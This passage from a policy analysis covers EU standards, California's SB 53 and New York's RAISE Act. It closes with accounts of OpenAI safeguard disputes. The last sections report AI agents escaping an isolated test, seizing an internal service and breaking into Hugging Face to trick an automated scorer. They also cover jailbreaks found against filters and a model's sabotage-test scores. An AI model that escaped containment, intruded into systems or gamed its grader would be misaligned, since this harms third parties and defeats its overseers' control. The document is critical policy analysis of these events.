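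A developer that follows the Code of Practice gets no such presumption. If the Commission thinks the developer's biological filters are too weak, the developer has to justify its own decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the filters had passed every test in a harmonised standard, the Commission would instead have to show that the filters still fell short of the law's requirements.

Harmonised standards, like the Code, are voluntary, though perhaps less so in practice. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) quotes an earlier finding by Gornet and Maxwell that, for other products, the presumption of conformity makes any other route to compliance "more costly and time-consuming".

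### Who could rebut the presumption

For frontier models, this would mainly be the Commission's job, because it enforces the rules. The Commission could do this most easily by showing that the developer had not met the standard, for example because the developer tested stronger filters than it released. It could also argue that the standard did not cover the problem. Under Article 40 of the Act (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*), the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover" the developer's obligations. Meeting a standard for biological filters would not protect a developer whose model escaped from a test environment. The hardest case for the Commission would be a model that fully met a relevant standard and was still too dangerous.

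The European Parliament and the member states can object to the standard itself. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's reference in the Official Journal. The Court of Justice can also interpret harmonised standards, because it ruled in James Elliott Construction (2016) that they form part of EU law.

The Commission has less control over what goes into a standard. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21's work but do not vote or draft. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the drafters follow the proper procedure and the result complies with the law. It can only refuse to publish the standard's reference.

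That is a reasonable safeguard for most products but would be a weak one here. Because Article 55 sets no limit on the remaining risk, a standard requiring filters to stop 90% of dangerous requests would arguably fit it as well as one requiring 99.9%. If the drafters included a pass mark, two private organisations could decide how much risk of a biological attack Europeans should accept.

### The standards that exist in late 2026

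Article 40 of the Act requires the Commission to request standards "without undue delay", including, "as applicable", for general-purpose models. The Commission's current request covers only systems the Act calls high-risk, such as AI used in hiring or policing. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to try the Code of Practice first, which could leave developers without legal certainty until at least 2030.

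The high-risk standards still give some idea of what a frontier standard might look like. The Commission seems to want performance standards, which set a result the product must achieve, rather than process standards, which set the steps a company must take. Its standardisation request describes harmonised standards as "performance-based", and its checklist for reviewing them calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves "no room for arbitrary choices". The checklist also calls for requirements on the product, not on the company's competence or resources. A standard for frontier safeguards that met those criteria would be far more demanding than OpenAI's test of "sufficiently minimized".

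The first standard to appear is still a process standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a quality management standard, which covers how a company governs, documents and controls its work on AI systems. A company could follow it fully and still sell a product with a poor filter. The drafters had little choice, because the relevant article of the Act requires this kind of quality management. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and the Commission's decision giving it legal effect to 14 October.

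CEN and CENELEC are also preparing standards for robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity, which could come closer to measuring performance. But *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) found that the planned work on robustness left generative and general-purpose models "largely uncovered".

Outside the EU system, the best-known international standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. Companies can be certified under it, but the certificate covers how they manage AI. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) stresses that the standard is not a technical specification for any individual system. The Commission considered using the standard for the Act's quality management requirement but rejected it, partly because it uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act.

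The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in the same year. It organises a company's work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets the company choose how much risk to tolerate. NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of foundation models, from 2024 and 2025, is more relevant because it covers biological weapons and safeguard testing, but it also leaves the acceptable level of risk to the developer. In 2025 NIST began a "zero drafts" project, which prepares early texts for standards bodies on topics such as testing and documentation.

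The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has published technical reports on capability tests, thresholds, safeguards and outside assessments. These reports are the most specific to frontier models of these documents, and a standards body would probably start from them. They describe methods and open problems but do not set a level that a safeguard has to reach.

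### California's duty to describe the use of standards

California's SB 53 refers to technical standards but does not create any. Its main provision, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (reproduced by Public.Law), requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" and how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to release a model.

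A developer can satisfy the first of these duties by explaining that it drew on NIST's framework and holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Both statements could be true and useful, but a reader could not judge from them whether the filters are good enough. The provision is weak because the standards it refers to do not cover whether safeguards are sufficient.

A good performance standard would only partly change this. SB 53 would still require a developer to describe its approach, and the developer could say that it uses the standard only selectively. But the law also requires developers to comply with their own frameworks and bans materially false statements about that compliance. Outsiders could then check a developer's promise to meet the standard. Any developer that declined to make that promise would have to explain why to customers and insurers, and perhaps one day to a jury deciding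 whether it had taken reasonable care.

### What a performance standard would have to fix

The tests that Anthropic and OpenAI ran in 2025 are hard to compare because each company chose its own attackers, questions and definition of success. A standard would have to specify at least five things. The table gives an invented example for biological misuse. No standards body has proposed these rules or numbers.

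| What the standard fixes | Invented rule | What a developer could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Novices seek help making a known pathogen from a fixed list; 200 people a year make a serious attempt | Plan for fewer or less capable attackers |
| Attacker effort | 59 skilled jailbreakers work separately for 100 hours each | Stop after a weekend |
| Test method | Attackers use the released product; outside biologists grade the answers to secret questions | Test an earlier system or easier questions |
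| Pass mark | No attacker gets usable answers to every question | Call the risk "sufficiently minimized" |
| Retest interval | Every three months, and before any change to the model or its filters | Rely on an old result |

The number of attackers, 59, comes from the pass mark. Suppose the drafters want good evidence that fewer than 5% of attackers would succeed. If the true rate were 5%, the chance that all 59 would fail would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So if all 59 fail, there is 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, provided that the attackers resemble real ones and work independently. OpenAI used 16 attackers for ChatGPT agent. With that many, a test in which every attacker failed would rule out only success rates above about 17% at the same confidence level.

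The 5% comes from the threat model. If 200 people a year try and 5% succeed, ten get all the help they need. The earlier example of a filter that stops 99% of requests assumed that one in 1,000 such people carries out an attack. At that rate, the expected number of attacks is 0.01 a year, which is the looser of the two limits in that example. If 2,000 people try, the success rate has to be below 0.5% to meet the same limit, and the test needs about 600 attackers, which takes 60,000 hours of work instead of 5,900.

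The figure of 200 would still be a guess, but everyone would use the same one, and critics could challenge it publicly without seeing any company's confidential files.

The pass mark can also fail careful developers. A system that only 1% of attackers could defeat, five times better than required, would still fail this test about 45% of the time, because one success among the 59 attackers is enough to fail it. If the standard used 93 attackers and allowed one success, the evidence would be about as strong and the same system would pass roughly three times in four. Choices like this are technical, and a committee of experts is well suited to make them, but the limit of 0.01 attacks a year is not a purely technical choice.

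Even a strict test would cover only what the testers attack. Anthropic's released product could have passed such a test every three months while its contractors used the same models without biological filters. A standard would need to separately require checks of every way people access the model.

### Slow drafting

The high-risk standards are a discouraging precedent. The Commission first requested them in 2023. Kroet (2025) reported that CEN and CENELEC were due to finish by August 2025 but had slipped to 2026. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The EU eventually adjusted the law to the standards' delay through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed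 the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a general reform of the system. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the Commission expects the reform to cut the average time needed to produce a standard from six years to four. At that pace, a frontier AI standard requested in January 2027 would be ready in 2031. By comparison, Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 to Fable 5.2 in 18 months.

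Two measures in the proposal could help more than the shorter average. Interim documents could support compliance before the full standard is ready, and the Commission could make more use of specifications written by other bodies. The Commission could also fall back on "common specifications", which it writes itself, although it told the Ombudsman it had no plans to do so for high-risk AI. Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the reform.

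Delay is a weaker objection if the standard covers only what changes slowly, such as the threat model and the acceptable number of attacks. A smaller technical body could then update the questions and attack methods every few months without revising the standard.

### Industry influence

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the drafting of AI standards. It also objected that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. The Commission replied that even its own officials could see only which national body had appointed each expert. It cited a survey finding that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. It also said that drafting technical rules requires people from industry.

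The survey is only modestly reassuring. A headcount doesn't measure who has time to write the drafts, and an independent consultant may have clients in the industry, which is why the complainants wanted consultants to name their clients. Money also matters, and the European Trade Union Confederation receives about €366,000 a year from the EU for its work on all standards, not just those for AI. On the other hand, an association of small businesses, not a large technology company, leads the group responsible for the quality management and risk management standards.

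The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, but asked the Commission to make the standards process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Industry influence would be harder to avoid for frontier models because only a handful of companies are subject to the rules, and they hold most of the evidence about how people attack their filters. Excluding them would produce a worse test. It is better to let their experts help design the test while a public authority sets how much risk it must rule out. Building rules often divide the work this way. A technical standard describes the furnace test for fire resistance, and the law sets how many minutes a part of the building must withstand it.

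### Tests that age within months

A test that is hard for attackers may become easy within months if someone publishes a new jailbreak. Developers may also learn to pass the test without making the model much safer, for example by training a filter on questions that resemble the official ones. Secret questions and human attackers who can adapt would reduce both problems. Frequent retesting would also help, but it would cost more.

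The presumption of conformity makes an outdated test more dangerous than an outdated guideline. Suppose a developer passes the test in January and a jailbreak that defeats its filters spreads in February. Until the next test, the developer could cite its pass, and the Commission would have to prove that the filters were no longer adequate. Under the Code, by contrast, the developer would have to update its own justification.

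This is a good reason to delay giving any frontier standard the full legal presumption, but not to delay the standard. Drafters could also write the standard so that a pass expires after three months, or as soon as the developer learns of a jailbreak that would have caused a fail.

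## What the California and New York laws require, September 2025 to early 2026

California and New York have no technical standard to hold developers to, so their laws require each large developer to write and follow its own rules. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026.

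After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts how the state should approach frontier models. In response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Under SB 53, the developer decides how to control the risk and makes its decision public. The state can penalise the developer for failing to do what it said it would or for misleading people.

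### What a developer has to describe

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. In the text reproduced by Public.Law, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters. Four of them bear most directly on whether safeguards are good enough:

- defining thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- applying mitigations, the law's word for safeguards, in light of the test results
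- reviewing the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

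The law sensibly treats effectiveness and adequacy as separate matters, but it defines neither. The word "approaches" weakens the duty further. A developer has to describe how it reviews adequacy, but nothing in the provision requires the review to find that the safeguards are adequate, or prevents a release if they are not. A framework stating that the chief executive reads the test results and decides would be thin, but it would describe an approach.

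Singer and Phillips-Robins read the provision a little more strictly, as requiring the company to explain why it believes its safeguards are adequate. Even on that reading, the company can choose its own test of adequacy. The legislature knew this when it voted. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the EU Code of Practice's rule that a developer may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable.

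When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

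The developer can redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

### What California can penalise

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists four kinds of violation. The examples in the table are invented.

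| Violation | Example involving safeguards |
|---|---|
| Failing to publish or send a compliant document | The framework leaves out how the developer reviews its safeguards |
| Failing to comply with its own framework | The framework promises filters on all traffic, but the developer switches them off for contractors |
| Making a materially false or misleading statement | The system card reports that a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, when tests found 80% |
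| Failing to report a critical safety incident | The developer learns that its model helped someone carry out a deadly attack and tells no one |

Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to need a framework. The section does not specify how to count violations, so a filter left off for 100 days might be one violation or a hundred. The only penalty it provides is financial, whereas SB 1047 would have let a court keep a model off the market.

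The reporting duty covers few safeguard failures. Apart from certain kinds of deception by a model, an incident counts only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. A jailbreak that circulates for a month without a known victim would not count, and neither, as far as anyone knows, would Anthropic's eleven months of unfiltered contractor traffic. Switching off a safeguard could still breach a developer's framework, depending on what the developer committed to in it. OpenAI faced the first public accusation of a breach in February 2026.

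SB 53's good-faith exception applies only to false or misleading statements. The developer must have made the statement honestly, and the statement must have been "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that wrongly said its filters were running could use the exception if it sincerely believed they were and had good reason to. The exception would not excuse the breach of the developer's framework, though a court could treat an honest mistake as less severe.

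Smaller frontier developers, which pass the computing threshold but not the revenue one, do not need a framework. The law forbids them to mislead people about catastrophic risk, but the penalty section names only large developers.

### Weak safeguards that a developer describes honestly

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue trains a model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon. The developer's framework covers all ten matters. Under the framework, five employees will spend two days before each release trying to get past the filters, and the company will consider its safeguards adequate if the filters stop at least 60% of dangerous requests. In the test, the filters stop 64%. The company releases the model and states in its system card that 36% of the dangerous requests got through, that no outsider checked the test, and that a serious risk of misuse remains.

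This company appears to comply with SB 53 because it has published its documents, kept its promise and told the truth, and it has no incident to report.

If this company's filter received 10,000 requests a year, as in the earlier filter example, and one answer were enough, the filter would let 3,600 requests through. There would be 3.6 expected attacks a year, 360 times the looser of the two limits in that example.

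Suppose a more careful competitor promises not to release a model unless its filters stop 99.5% of dangerous requests, then releases one whose filters stop 99%. Its model is far safer than its rival's, but it has broken the law. It could owe a penalty of up to $1 million, so its lawyers would probably advise it to promise less next time.

The competitor could also have lowered the figure in its framework before the release. SB 53 would then have required it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the justification. It is unclear whether a court would let a developer rely on a change it had not yet published. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a company can discard a commitment "even at the expense of public safety" by publishing an updated policy. Publicity might still discourage some changes, since weakening a promise just before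 a release looks bad.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also argues that a company could state that it does essentially nothing about these risks. That may be an exaggeration, because SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a document with no protocols arguably isn't a framework. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the duty as explaining "whether and how" developers manage the risks, which would help a company that did nothing. The definition wouldn't exclude the company with the 60% test, because that company has a protocol, even if it is weak.

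The attorney general would have a better chance if the company had announced that its safeguards were adequate without giving the figures. The company could reply that it meant adequate by the test in its framework. But good faith alone would not excuse a misleading statement, and a court might have to decide whether it was reasonable to call a 60% filter adequate, which is the closest SB 53 comes to an outside test of sufficiency.

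Under this rule, OpenAI would take a risk by repeating its July 2025 claim that users of ChatGPT agent "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes OpenAI had considered. A cautious developer can avoid that risk by claiming less, as the company with the 64% filter did. The rule therefore deters exaggeration more than it improves safeguards.

SB 53 creates no new liability for harms caused by AI, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes. Victims of an attack that used the model could still sue the company for negligence, and its admission that it knew of a serious risk would help them.

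### The RAISE Act after its amendments

Hochul approved the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amendments replaced the act's main text with one much closer to SB 53, removing the ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 and that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

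The false-statement ban, its good-faith exception and the four kinds of violation are nearly the same as California's. The table shows the main differences.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" the ten matters | "In detail", how the developer "handles" them |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
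| Alternative to three-monthly reports on internal use | A reasonable schedule that the developer sets | A reasonable schedule that the state agrees to |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Power to make rules | The Office of Emergency Services can recognise equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents | A new office can make rules to implement the act |

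Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* concludes that the two laws require identical frameworks. The frameworks must cover the same ten matters, but New York's wording seems somewhat stricter because it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which suggests what the company actually does. California's law uses "approaches," which could cover a general philosophy. "In detail" also gives New York's attorney general a reason to challenge a vague framework.

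California lawmakers probably left the phrase out deliberately. Before SB 53 passed, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations thanked the bill's sponsor for changing how much detail frameworks needed.

A framework containing only a promise to "review safeguards in line with industry best practice" might therefore meet California's requirements but not New York's. The framework from the company with the 60% test gives the number of testers, the length of the test and the pass mark, so it is probably detailed enough for both states.

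### What New York's new office can do

New York's RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and makes large developers share the office's costs. From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a statement of the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The office can require more information, but the act gives it no power to refuse a statement over weak safeguards, so the filing doesn't work like a licence. A developer that fails to file a statement, or to correct false information in it, can owe $1,000 a day.

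The office's power to make rules could matter more. It can adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". It can also consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as making developers send it their frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the office's rulemaking and enforcement authority "broad" and suggests that the department may seek a leading role in AI like the one it already has in cybersecurity.

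The office probably could not require filters to stop 99% of dangerous requests. The additional requirements the act mentions all concern information, and a minimum level of performance would be a new duty. The legislature had also just removed a test of unreasonable risk from the act, which makes it hard to argue that the office may bring one back. A developer would almost certainly challenge such a rule in court.

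A rule explaining what "in detail" means would be much easier to defend, and it may be the most useful thing the office can do about adequacy. The office could require every framework to state how many people attack the safeguards and for how long, what result counts as a pass, and how much remaining risk the developer accepts. It could also require developers to publish the results in the same form. These requirements would not force a developer to improve a weak filter, but they would let outsiders compare companies that now report different tests in different ways.

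The act gives the office no power to reject a framework either. Developers do not have to send the office their frameworks unless it makes a rule requiring them to. If the office considers a published framework too vague, it can refer the case to the attorney general, who can sue the developer for failing to publish a compliant document. The court would then decide whether the framework's description was detailed enough, and would not rule on whether the safeguards were adequate.

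The federal government could also challenge both states' laws. Davis Wright Tremaine points to an executive order from President Trump that directs federal agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

### The case for trust but verify, and its critics

The fullest defence of this design is *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment with Scott Singer as lead writer. It argues that if policymakers write detailed rules too early, they may entrench ones that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later policies. In the meantime, companies design their own safeguards because they hold much of the technical expertise.

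The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to start with transparency and build an evidence base.

On this view, it is not necessarily a flaw that the company with the 64% filter complies. The public might never learn how weak the filter was without the law, which lets legislators read the system card and decide that companies need a minimum standard. But passing a new law takes months at best, and anyone can use the model in the meantime.

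Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it identifies from a model already in use. The company may have promised to do so in its framework, but the law does not require that promise. The group was arguing against copying SB 53 as a federal law, and it called the state law a good first step. The Carnegie report accepts that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

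The Carnegie report argues that the "trust but verify" approach empowers government bodies to check companies' claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that SB 53 provides no systematic way to do this, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The critics have the better argument here. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. The 2025 California report had warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification was necessary.

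The evidence may also be less useful than the Carnegie report suggests it could be, because each developer still chooses its own tests. The Assembly committee noted that existing model cards vary widely and can make some models look safer than they are. SB 53 encourages developers to match industry best practice in their disclosures, but does not require them to.

Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* is more scathing, arguing that a law like SB 53 would not have prevented Chernobyl but would have given "an appearance of regulatory oversight". The essay adds that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash. By itself, this is weak evidence against disclosure laws, since disclosure may have prevented other failures, but the essay also asks what would make a company respond to the information it publishes.

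The customers and investors who are usually expected to act on disclosures may not do much about this kind of risk. A business that buys a coding assistant bears little of the risk that someone else will use the same model to make a weapon. It may even prefer weaker filters because they block fewer harmless requests. If disclosure improves biological safeguards, it will probably do so mainly by persuading legislators to act, which is the Carnegie report's aim.

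Anthropic supported SB 53 for a different reason, telling legislators that without the law, competition could increasingly tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The law makes it harder to do this quietly, but a developer can still weaken its framework openly, and other developers would face the same pressure to follow.

Some of the Carnegie report's contributors have an interest in the design they defend. Singer was also a lead writer of the 2025 report that inspired SB 53. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 work and contributed to the new report, has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI. They are not neutral judges of how well the law works, though their argument may still be right and their experience helps make the report useful.

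According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Newsom has conceded that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". In November 2026, a week after the Carnegie report, his office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

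## Two disputes over OpenAI's safeguards, February and July 2026

SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Within days, a watchdog group accused the company of violating its Preparedness Framework, which the new law required it to follow. In July, other OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, and critics asked whether OpenAI had violated the framework. Both disputes depended largely on how to interpret the framework, which OpenAI had written.

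### What a High rating in cybersecurity called for

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a High model as one that removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its main cybersecurity tests. In one, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for the previous Codex model. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but could not rule it out. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was more definite, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

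A High rating triggers several protections under the framework, including safeguards against misuse, which are meant to stop outsiders from using the model to attack someone. It also triggers safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages research while the company is using it heavily for its own work.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found that the company's safeguards against misuse sufficiently minimised the risk. Testers had found six jailbreaks that worked on every example they tried, and the UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that the six did not justify delaying the release and promised to fix them.

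The February dispute was about misalignment. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, saw no sign of the required misalignment safeguards. The group later listed OpenAI's release under "Evading the rules" in its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

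### OpenAI's reading of its own rule

OpenAI had anticipated the objection in a note in the system card. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and "could give the impression" that any internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity needed these safeguards, however autonomous the model was. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It promised to make this clearer in future versions of the framework.

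The table compares the two readings for a High model that the company uses heavily inside its own business.

| Long-range autonomy | Safeguards on the Midas Project's reading | Safeguards on OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Required | Required |
| Absent | Required | Not required |
| Uncertain | Required | Unclear |

OpenAI's version is a sensible rule, because a model that can hack but can't follow a long plan is much less likely to succeed at copying itself out of the company or sabotaging research over weeks. But it may not be the rule OpenAI published. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". He thought OpenAI was calling the criteria ambiguous to avoid admitting that it had not followed its plan.

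OpenAI did not claim to have adequate safeguards of this kind, so on the Midas Project's reading, the company would have struggled to show that it had complied. OpenAI had been monitoring its employees' use of Codex models for five months, but only after the fact. It conceded that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to support a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

### How OpenAI judged autonomy

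OpenAI still had to show, on its own reading, that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no robust tests or threshold for this, so it relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks through a computer's command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in the proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

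Other results in the system card are mixed. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios it was given by Irregular, an outside security lab. But OpenAI wrote that the simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still discovering new results after tens of hours of work. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

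Working for tens of hours on a security problem doesn't prove that a model could plan and conceal sabotage. But without a threshold, nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much autonomy would have required the safeguards.

OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but as lacking autonomy because it had not seen enough evidence of autonomy. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, the safeguards would probably have been required even on OpenAI's own reading. This seems to me the weakest part of the company's position.

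Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, gave a related warning. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1 when Apollo told it to sabotage another model, compared with 0.66 for its predecessor. Apollo found little deception when it had not asked for any, but said the gains might weaken safety arguments "that rely primarily on inability". OpenAI's argument about autonomy relied partly on the model's inability.

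### No ruling on the February complaint

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so the Midas Project could publish its reading but not ask a court to adopt it under that law.

It is still unclear whether the office looked into the complaint. Its silence in February doesn't imply that it accepted or rejected OpenAI's interpretation.

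### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it did not intend to release. It had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated environment to keep the models off the internet.

The isolation failed, and between 11 and 13 July, AI agents running on the two models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting platform. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, counted about 700 participating agents. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer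 worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI described several earlier warnings.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent get disallowed internet access | Leaders responsible for incidents had still not grasped the significance of the agents' communications in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
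| 4–5 July | An internal service failed, and staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found, and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet by another route and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| 19–21 July | Another alert led staff to the cause | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public the next day |

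Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The report is candid and shows who judged in practice whether these safeguards were adequate. On 27 June, it was whichever staff were on call. In July, people at OpenAI knew that agents had taken over part of its research infrastructure, and they resumed testing two days later, apparently satisfied with the repairs. OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this more bluntly as a failure to act on several warning signs.

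METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' step-by-step reasoning, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the decisions in May, June and early July to continue.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach to the state, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

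### Whether the July models were Critical

OpenAI's framework has a level above High, called Critical. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, describes two ways a model can reach it in cybersecurity. The model can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws across many well-defended real-world systems, or it can devise and carry out an entirely new strategy for attacking a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

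Calvin said the prototype looked "awfully like" a Critical model. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the definition, read plainly, covered the attack, because the agents had worked independently over a weekend, trying different approaches and combining several unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

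Johnston also recognized that OpenAI could dispute this. The definition refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the agents may not have used any of the most severe kind, such as a flaw that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

Another reason for doubt is that the agents exploited only Hugging Face and one other outside service, which is hardly "many" systems, though a model may be able to do more than it did on one occasion. The second route to Critical fits better, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But someone would still have to decide whether the strategy was entirely new, whether the target was well defended, and whether the work of 700 agents counts as the ability of one model. I think the critics had a good case, but the definition is not clear enough to settle the question.

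The answer mattered because OpenAI had pledged to "halt further development" of a Critical model. According to Nolan, the halt would last until OpenAI had "specified" safeguards and security standards suitable for that level. Read literally, this would let OpenAI resume development once it had written the standards, even if it had not yet met them.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and under the oversight of its Safety and Security Committee.

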